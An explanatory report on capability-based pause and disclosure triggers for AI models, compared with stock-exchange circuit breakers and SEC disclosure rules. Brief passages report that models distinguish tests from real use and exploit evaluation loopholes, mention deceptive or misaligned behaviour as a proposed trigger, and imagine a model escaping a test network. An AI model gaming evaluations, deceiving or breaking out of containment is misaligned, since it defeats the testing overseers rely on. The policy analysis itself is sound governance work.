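# Triggers for pausing or disclosing AI deployments after sudden capability gains

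## What a pause or disclosure trigger consists of

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, and release new ones every few months. Developers discover much of what a new model can do only by testing it. Tests sometimes show that it can do something the previous model could not, such as breaking into a computer network unaided or guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work. The developer must then decide, usually with little evidence, whether to release the model, hold it back or tell the authorities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for governments, which it calls an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that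 do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to pause, restrict, re-test or report once a system meets it. Setting it in advance matters because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find its risks acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make this point about limits on estimated risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and it applies to any other kind of limit.

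### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what to measure, how often to measure it, the threshold, who decides, what action follows, how long the action lasts and the release condition. The release condition is what someone must show, or how much time must pass, before the pause ends. For example, a hypothetical developer has 50 exercises in which a model must break into a small test network without human help. Its current model solves 12. Its rule for later models might read as follows.

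| Part | The invented rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Exercises solved, out of 50, with the best tools and prompts the testers can devise |
| Threshold | 30 |
| Frequency | Before every release, and every three months afterwards |
| Who decides | The head of security, whom the product team cannot overrule |
| Action | Nobody outside the company gets access, and the regulator receives a report within three days |
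| Duration | 60 days, after which the board must renew the hold or end it |
| Release condition | Outside testers spend ten working days trying to get the model to attack a network despite its safeguards, and fail |

The measure is hard to define because a model may fail an exercise it would pass with different prompts, further training or better tools, or pass one only because it has memorised a similar task. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the early versions of such rules, gives both warnings in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The table mentions tools and prompts because a rule that leaves out how hard the testers must try lets a developer stay under the threshold by trying less.

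The duration can also conflict with the release condition if the sixty days run out while the outside testers are still succeeding. Under the hypothetical rule, the board then decides what to do. A stricter rule would keep the hold until the testers fail, and a looser one would let it lapse.

Release conditions, which determine when a limit is lifted, have had little attention, according to Finke (2026). Finke's paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty capping the computation that states may use to train a model. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties it surveys sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement, and they mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. A good release condition should be accurate, so that it is met only when the danger has passed, and verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether it has been met. Finke's central difficulty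 is that these two aims generally conflict, which is also a problem for a single company's pause. A calendar date is perfectly verifiable but carries no information about risk, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the interval preparing a larger push. A panel of experts could track the risk more closely, but its members and the governments bound by its verdict may weigh the dangers differently. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the later conditions, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

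The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, and the letter did not specify how to measure whether another system was more powerful.

### Level, jump and incident triggers

A level trigger, such as the rule of 30 exercises, fires when a model reaches a stated capability, no matter how slowly it got there. A jump trigger fires when capability, or a proxy for it, grows by more than a stated amount since the last check, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set percentage. Suppose the developer adds a jump trigger at a gain of more than 10 exercises. Successive models that solve 12, 20, 28 and 31 exercises would never set off the jump trigger,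 although the last one crosses the 30-exercise level. A model that solves 18 after its predecessor solved 3 would set it off, even though 18 is far below 30.

How often a developer tests therefore changes what a jump trigger catches. If the developer skips the test at 20, the same series of models sets off the trigger, because 12 to 28 is a gain of 16. The scale also matters, because a model that already solves 45 of the 50 exercises can gain only five more, whatever else it has learned to do. The jump trigger then cannot fire until someone writes harder exercises.

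An incident trigger fires when a system does something, or someone does something with it, such as when the model leaves the test network and enters a real company's server, or a criminal uses it to enter one. This trigger doesn't require a theory of which test score is dangerous, but it fires after the event, and for some harms the first event may be the catastrophe the rule was supposed to prevent.

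In a fourth case, the developer acts because its tests can no longer show that a dangerous capability is absent. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They add that testing has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

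Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes a workable version of this kind of trigger. Most tests are much easier than the dangerous act itself. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about pathogens probably cannot guide an amateur through making a weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to do so. Karnofsky therefore proposes preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. A model that does well there might still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer has no practical way to find out and should assume a strong possibility that the capability is present. Some such stopping point is necessary because, as the earlier Carnegie Endowment paper concedes, testers will probably never fully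 rule a capability out, so a rule that required complete proof of absence would be triggered by every model.

### What stops, and who hears about it

A pause can apply to training, internal deployment, or public release. Pausing training stops work on a model that is still learning, while finished models stay in use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Suspending it takes the model away from the company's engineers and from any automated agents that run on it. Holding back public release lets training and internal use continue.

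Which activity a trigger should stop depends on where the harm would come from. If the worry is that outside users will ask for weapons advice, withholding release removes most of the danger, provided nobody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the model itself might break into other computers, withholding release does little, because the model is already running inside the company. A rule can also stop different activities at different levels of risk. In 2024, OpenAI's framework barred deployment at one level and further development at a higher one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, so a trigger for an open model achieves very little unless it takes effect before release.

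Reporting to a regulator is different from publishing. A confidential report can include details of an attack that would be reckless to publish, and it goes to a body that may have power to act. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the regulator might hold a veto, or that the company might need its permission to go ahead. Publication reaches customers, investors, outside researchers and rivals, who have no such power but can check the company's account or protect themselves. A disclosure trigger therefore has to specify the recipient, the contents and the deadline, but it doesn't have to include a pause.

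### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Existing rules base their thresholds mainly on training compute, capability or estimated risk. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about what 53,000 of these chips would perform in a week. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, calculating it costs little, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets.

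Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is itself only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared. The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ a year from now, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch it.

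Compute thresholds can also miss sudden gains, because much improvement now comes after the main training run and adds little or nothing to the compute they count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later enhancements such as fine-tuning can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, though fine-tuning usually uses only about 1% as much compute as the main run. Developers can also let a model compute for longer during inference, when it produces its answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) illustrates this with a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts or reason at length. Ansari compares compute thresholds from the EU, the US and the UK, none of which includes inference; the US threshold is no longer in force. Effective compute, which adjusts the raw figure for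 better algorithms, tracks capability more closely but is much harder to measure.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter for deciding when to notify the regulator and test a model, but should not by itself determine which safeguards the model needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes compute as the threshold for the pause itself, because no set of evaluations can cover every risk. That is a fair point about dangers nobody has thought to test for. But the same paper proposes that an expert panel revise the limit as algorithms improve, using capability evaluations among other tools, so the pause would still depend partly on evaluations.

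A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies this as the most common type in developers' own policies, and Koessler and colleagues regard it as the key trigger for fast responses, including pauses. Capability is more closely tied to danger than compute is, and it is easier to assess than risk. But capability thresholds are hard to word. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants split over whether such red lines work. One of them, thinking of AI systems that improve themselves, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. For example, it is easy to check whether a model can solve 30 of 50 exercises, but solving them is not itself the danger.

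Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use them routinely. American aviation rules hold that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers lack the accident records and well-understood failure modes that those industries have, and a company that must stay below a number has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define the risk they would tolerate, work out roughly which capabilities would push risk above that level, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities.

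### If-then commitments and tripwire capabilities

The usual way to turn a capability threshold into an obligation is an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky calls X a "tripwire capability." In the Carnegie Endowment paper's worked example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The imagined actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer whose model reaches that point may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot store the model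 that securely should not keep it, which in practice means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire. For the same reason, the commitment needs a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the capability is close.

Triggers are appealing partly for political reasons. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the sceptics are agreeing to little beyond the cost of testing.

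Not every worrying ability deserves a tripwire. Karnofsky asks for a plausible route to harm, safeguards that take long preparation, a description precise enough to guide a limit eval, and some prospect that the capability will arrive soon. The potential damage must also be very large: a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Large-scale fraud might fail that test, because banks could strengthen their defences after the first incidents. Six candidates remain:

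- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
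- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

The Carnegie Endowment paper admits that the framework suits discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents. It also admits that voluntary commitments are unlikely to hold against large commercial opportunities, and that a developer that keeps its word may fall behind one that made no promise. The paper therefore allows an escape clause, under which a company may drop the commitment if a rival outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model, whether or not the company's own model is safe.

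*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the conditions people would have written in 2020 have already been met, or nearly so, and that companies should pause as though they had committed to them. One condition is that AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". Companies are not bound by commitments they never made, and it is easy to choose conditions after the fact. Even if this condition had been written in 2020, it would have been incomplete because it has no measure of deception and no threshold. The post also says that the appropriate safeguards are unknown, so a pause would have no stated way to end.

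## Trading halts in stock markets

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had a circuit breaker with a published threshold, a set duration and a procedure for resuming trading. The exchanges have rewritten it several times, usually after a crash exposed a fault. Economists still disagree about whether a halt calms a falling market or speeds up the fall.

### From Black Monday to the flash crash

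On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, the official purpose of the trading-halt rule that followed was to improve the flow of information during extreme price movements and give people more chance to assess it. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued that trading had partly broken down during the crash anyway, so the alternative to planned halts was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

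The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, approved the first version of the rule in 1988. It halted trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400 points, which were then drops of about 12% and 19%. The thresholds stayed the same while share prices rose. By July 1996 they equaled drops of only 4.5% and 7%, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made today's rule permanent.

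The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, and the circuit breaker fired for the first time at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October, when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later pointed out that the Dow had fallen at least that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that the market had run short of buyers. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, also records a suspicion that the thresholds may have encouraged people to sell as soon as the first halt ended, because they were low and close together and everyone knew that the second would end the day's trading.

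In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the thresholds much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too loose for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow fell about 9%, then recovered within minutes. The fall did not reach 10%, and the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 anyway. About 14% of individual securities fell at least 10% from their price at 2:40, and some traded at one cent. A separate safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at about 2:45, when the wider fall was ending.

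In response to the flash crash, the exchanges lowered the market-wide thresholds and extended the hours in which they apply. They also introduced limits for single stocks, because an index can move by a tolerable amount while some of its members trade at absurd prices.

### The market-wide rule today

The present rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, with its close on the previous trading day. For example, CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* reports that the index fell 334.89 points to 7,353.73 on 5 November 2026, so the rule compared that day's levels with the previous close of 7,688.62.

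| Fall from previous close | Index level on 5 November 2026 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 7,150.42 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 6,689.10 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | 6,150.90 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The day's loss was 4.4%, which left the index about 203 points above Level 1 at the close.

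A central data processor calculates the three levels before the market opens and checks the index against them every second from 9:30 a.m. When the index crosses a level, the processor notifies the exchanges, and each halts the stocks it lists. Options markets stop too, and CME halts its stock-index futures. Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger a halt only once a day. After a Level 1 halt, the next halt comes only when the index is 13% below the previous day's close. The exception after 3:25 p.m. protects the orderly close at 4 p.m., when exchanges set the day's official prices.

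Fifteen minutes is a minimum because each stock has to reopen through an auction, in which its exchange looks for a single price at which to match buy and sell orders. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the auction price on two of the group's exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, must lie within preset limits. If no such price exists, the system widens the limits and tries again after five minutes. A stock that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. waits for the closing auction. Reopening therefore depends on both the time elapsed and whether buyers and sellers can agree on a price. CME reopens its futures five minutes before stocks can reopen, which gives traders a current estimate of the market's value.

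The SEC's order also requires large trading firms to take part in a test of the halt messages at least once a year. After a halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. A fall of more than 5% prompts a review even without a halt.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

The single-stock rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, stops trades outside a moving band of prices. The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. According to SEC staff, it was phased in, starting with larger and more heavily traded securities. The rule has two stages, according to a 2013 notice in the Federal Register. The band blocks mistaken trades and prices caused by a momentary lack of buyers or sellers, and a trading pause then gives the market time to absorb a real change in value.

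The LULD Plan sets the band around a reference price, usually the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either side for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and 10% for most other shares above $3. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares and for all shares at $3 or less.

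Suppose a share in the S&P 500 opens at $25.00. The opening price is the first reference price, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. After bad news, the five-minute average price falls to $24.60. A new average replaces the reference price only if it differs by at least 1%. This one differs by 1.6%, so the band moves down to $23.37–$25.83. Sellers keep cutting their prices until the cheapest shares on offer anywhere cost $23.37, the lower limit.

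The share is now in a "limit state", which can last 15 seconds. If buyers take every share offered at $23.37, or the sellers withdraw their offers, normal trading continues. If any offers remain after 15 seconds, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five. The share then reopens by auction. If the auction price is $22.00, that becomes the new reference price, with a band from $20.90 to $23.10, and the share can keep falling.

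Because the band follows the price, it catches only fast moves. A share that fell half a per cent every five minutes would stay inside its band all day and lose about a third of its value. The market-wide rule would catch such a slide in the index because its baseline stays fixed during the day, but that baseline resets every night. By 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 had fallen more than 10% from its October high, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*, without a one-day fall near 7%.

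The single-stock rule worked worst on 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening and many single-security pauses followed, a large proportion of them in exchange-traded funds. Such a fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Professional traders normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, some shares in the baskets had not opened and others were paused, so nobody knew what the baskets were worth and traders could not do this safely. Many held back, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings and hit their own limits, which paused trading in those funds too. Each pause followed the rule, but together the pauses removed prices that traders needed to value other securities.

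Later changes addressed parts of this problem. The company that calculates the S&P 500 began to use consolidated prices from across the exchanges, which the New York Stock Exchange believes made the index more accurate during the halts of March 2020. The reopening auctions described above also seem to help. The Working Group found that in March 2020, funds were less likely to pause again within half an hour if they had reopened on an exchange that widened its auction limits step by step. In October 2023, the exchanges filed a proposal to move nearly all exchange-traded funds to the tier with narrower 5% bands, which the LULD Plan website still lists as proposed.

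### The case for halts and the magnet effect

According to *Critical Market Crashes*, a study of what precedes crashes, a trading halt gives brokers time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more cash from those who bought shares with borrowed money. The study adds that halts make clear how little unbalanced selling a market can absorb. But it also gives a reason to doubt their benefit, since France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest cumulative losses.

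The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that theoretical models also tend to support halts when some traders know more than others, and cites a 1991 paper by Greenwald and Stein. In their account, people who would buy cheap shares stay out of the market during a crash because they cannot tell what price they will pay when their order goes through. A pause followed by an auction lets them see the price forming, so they come back.

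The main objection to trading halts is the magnet effect, the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the behaviour it is meant to stop. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994. A fund that must sell a million shares by the end of the day would normally sell in small batches through the afternoon, since selling everything at once pushes the price down. But if the market is down 6% and a halt is due at 7%, the fund may be locked out if it waits, so it sells immediately and accepts a worse price. Other sellers do the same, and their combined orders trigger the halt. Subrahmanyam's model also predicts that if there is a second market, traders worried about a halt in the main one will move there, which shifts some of the volatility to that market. This is one reason American halts cover stocks, options and futures together.

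In "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing compare the same model market with and without a breaker and find a magnet effect. Vereckey describes the mechanism in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. During a halt, investors must keep whatever shares they hold, however bad the news. Few want to be in that position, so the price has to fall far enough to tempt somebody to buy the shares that others are selling. Selling gets heavier and the necessary discount grows as the market nears the threshold. In the model, a breaker lowers share prices generally, and volatility climbs steeply near the threshold. The chance of a halt there also rises at an increasing rate as the market approaches one.

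To test this, the four economists used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, with the rise in volatility accelerating close to the threshold. These results fit the model, but they may also partly reflect the turbulence that usually follows a 6% fall, with or without a breaker. Full halts are too rare to separate the two explanations cleanly.

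Older studies mostly concern daily price limits on single securities, which differ from halts because trading can continue within the limit. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports that their results conflict. A study of 439 Taiwanese stocks in 2000 found a magnet effect at both the upper and lower limits, and another study found one in Korea. Arak and Cook found the opposite in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to turn back. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes the magnet effect, where it occurs, to traders' fear of being stuck with a position they cannot sell. It also cites research from Tehran in which institutional investors contributed more to the effect than other investors. This suggests that the effect is not simply a panic among amateurs.

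*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used a simulated market to test both measures. With the same width and time window, they were about equally effective at stopping price falls caused by mistaken orders. According to the paper, this result may not hold when the underlying value of shares changes, or when a circuit breaker covers an index rather than individual stocks.

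### China in 2016, the United States in 2020 and Korea in 2026

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent 2015. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days, and the second time the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities then withdrew the rule.

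A subcommittee advising the SEC saw evidence of a magnet effect in China, where selling intensified near the 7% threshold as people tried to trade before the market shut. It therefore recommended in 2016 raising the first American threshold back to 10%. Chen thinks China's threshold was too tight for such a volatile market. The spacing of China's two thresholds probably mattered too. They were two percentage points apart and the second ended trading for the day, much like the American rule that had performed badly in October 1997.

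The American thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% went untested until the arrival of COVID-19, when Level 1 fired four times in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at its lowest | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

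The halt mechanism worked for stocks and funds, with all 9,000-plus stopping promptly. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Futures stopped later because CME staff had to halt them by hand after hearing about the stock halts on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the minutes between.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group thought they had, because prices were less volatile afterwards. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence that they had a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no trading beforehand to compare with. Volatility also normally falls during the morning, and some stocks became more volatile after they reopened.

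The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, arguing that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. This argument is weak because the theory concerns how fast prices fall before a halt, and where they settle later is little evidence of that. The group's better example is 11 March, when the index came close to the 7% threshold but fell no further than 6.07%.

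Evidence on the minutes before the halts is mixed. The Golub Center observed that prices appeared to fall faster as the decline neared 7%. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased once trading resumed. The Federation is the exchanges' trade body, and exchanges also helped to write the Working Group's report, so neither source is disinterested. Chen saw no obvious sign in the March 2020 data that the market had stopped functioning, and thinks it would probably have coped without the halts. He suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely only on the size of the fall.

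Korea has since provided a much harder test of the question. Its circuit breaker halts trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% below the previous close and stays there for a minute, with further thresholds at 15% and 20%. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported the eighth halt of the year on 29 July, during a sell-off in semiconductor shares. The ninth came on 15 October. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported the tenth on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened and a few hours after Wall Street fell 4.4%.

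Ten halts in just over ten months suggest that an 8% fall was no longer exceptional for the KOSPI, in which two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, carry great weight. By Chen's argument, the threshold had become too tight. According to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), the index ended 15 October down 7.57%, a slightly smaller fall than the one that had halted trading soon after noon. The halt may have limited the fall, or the selling may have been nearly over. American funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading during a halt in Seoul, at prices that may drift from the value of their holdings, so some of the trading can move elsewhere, as Subrahmanyam's second model predicts.

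### Halts ordered by people

Some halts depend on judgement. When a listed company is about to publish material information, which a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to trade, its exchange can halt trading in the share until the news is out. This kind of halt has an unusually good release condition, because trading restarts once the reason for the halt, investors' lack of information, is gone. Exchanges also have discretion under Limit Up-Limit Down. If the highest price buyers will pay is below the band but the lowest price sellers will accept is above the band's lower limit, the 15-second clock doesn't start, but the listing exchange may pause trading in the share if it looks abnormal.

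PolicyRisk's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data* summarises the New York Stock Exchange's 2025 changes to its rules for trading halts. A halt now officially begins when the listing exchange declares it, even if the notice reaches traders late, and the exchange can review any trades made in between. A new category of halt covers failures or serious delays in the shared feed of market prices, without which traders cannot know the going price.

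The SEC has a stronger power under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act. It can suspend trading in any security for up to ten business days, without a prior hearing, if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require this. Typical grounds are doubts about the accuracy of a company's public statements or signs of share price manipulation. The SEC can also stop all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but only after the President confirms that he does not disapprove.

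In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not extend a suspension past the ten-day limit by repeatedly renewing it on the same set of facts. The agency had kept a company called Canadian Javelin suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. Normal trading does not always resume when a suspension ends. If a share trades outside the exchanges, a broker must generally review current information about the company and satisfy FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, before it can publish prices again.

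## Disclosure duties of listed companies

A trading halt for pending news ends when the company publishes the news, so it depends on separate rules about when companies must disclose news. American rules mostly list particular events and set a deadline for each. European law imposes a general duty to publish but allows delay.

### Material information

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the fact significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. This definition is harder to apply to an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation.

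The Court dealt with that problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. It was in fact talking to Combustion Engineering, which agreed in December 1978 to buy it for $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. Some lower courts had treated merger talks as immaterial until the parties agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

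Suppose an AI developer has a billion shares worth $100 each. A new model behaves badly in testing, and managers see a 10% chance that they will have to withhold it for a year, which would cut the company's value by $30 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, or $3 a share. They also see a 90% chance of a short delay costing $200 million, an expected loss of 18 cents a share. The year-long delay is less likely but matters far more to investors. If further tests raise its probability to 50%, its expected loss becomes $15 a share.

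The Court named no figure at which an expected loss becomes material, so companies and their lawyers have to judge, and a court may later disagree. Materiality also depends on the company's size. An expected loss of $3 billion is 3% of the value of a developer worth $100 billion, but 0.1% of the value of a company worth $3 trillion. Harm to outsiders counts only if it would matter to investors, for instance through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

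American securities law imposes no general duty to disclose material information. The Court wrote in *Basic* that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), it confirmed that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), over a half-truth (a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out) but not over a pure omission. Basic could therefore have declined to comment on the merger talks, but it could not deny them.

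Nasdaq's rules require listed companies to promptly publish material information that is likely to affect the value of their shares or influence investors. In unusual circumstances, a company may withhold information if it can keep it confidential and releasing it would harm the company's legitimate plans. Nasdaq can discipline or delist a company that breaks this rule, but investors generally cannot sue over the breach.

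### American rules with a deadline

American companies use Form 8-K to disclose specified events between quarterly and annual reports. These events include major contracts, bankruptcy and the departure of a chief executive. Other rules set different deadlines for selective disclosure and for failures at stock exchanges.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, most items | The event | Four business days | The public |
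| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company's decision that a cyber incident is material | Four business days | The public |
| Regulation FD, accidental disclosure | A senior official learns of the disclosure | 24 hours, or the start of the next trading day in New York if later | The public |
| Regulation SCI | Responsible staff have reason to conclude that a system has failed or an intruder has entered it | Immediately, with a written notice within 24 hours | The SEC |

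Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in July 2023, requires a company to describe the nature, scope and timing of a material cyber incident and its likely effect on the business. The filing deadline runs from the date the company decides the incident is material, so a company could delay its report by delaying that decision. The rule therefore requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. A company that does not yet know the full effect must still file on time, identify the missing information and amend the report later.

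The company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days on national-security grounds. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC.

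Under Regulation FD, in force since 2000, a company that deliberately gives material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must publish that information at the same time. The regulation does not cover recipients who have agreed to keep the information confidential, and it generally does not cover customers, government officials or outside safety testers. A listed AI developer can therefore let testers examine an unreleased model for months without disclosing this publicly.

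Regulation SCI applies to stock exchanges, clearing agencies and other organisations that run the market's essential computer systems. It covers disruptions, intrusions and failures to operate as the rules require. The organisation must notify the SEC without waiting to establish the cause, then send updates until it has finished investigating. It includes incidents with little or no effect in a quarterly report or its own records. It must also tell affected members promptly, although it can delay news of an intrusion if disclosure would endanger its systems or the investigation. Every quarter it reports material changes to its systems, even without an incident.

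### How Item 1.05 has worked

Several thousand companies were subject to Item 1.05, but they filed only a few dozen reports under it in its first year. Some of the earliest reports concerned incidents that the company had not found to be material. Microsoft detected Russian state-sponsored hackers in its email on 12 January 2024 and filed on 19 January, the fourth business day after detection. It reported no material effect on its operations and had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report a few days later about an intrusion it had learned of on 12 December.

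Such reports were fast but gave investors little information, and they made it harder to distinguish serious incidents from minor ones. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC division that oversees company disclosure, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. He suggested reporting the rest under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. Many companies then did this.

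Fast disclosure can also be less accurate. UnitedHealth discovered an attack on its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare, on 21 February 2024 and reported it within a day or so, blaming a suspected state-linked group. About a week later, Change Healthcare confirmed that the attackers were BlackCat, a criminal ransomware gang. The first report also gave no estimate of the cost, which eventually reached billions of dollars. But hospitals and pharmacies quickly learned from it why their payments had stopped.

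AT&T's case shows how long the national-security exception can delay disclosure. The company learned on 19 April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T disclosed the theft in a filing on 12 July, 84 days after first hearing of it. The records covered nearly all its mobile customers.

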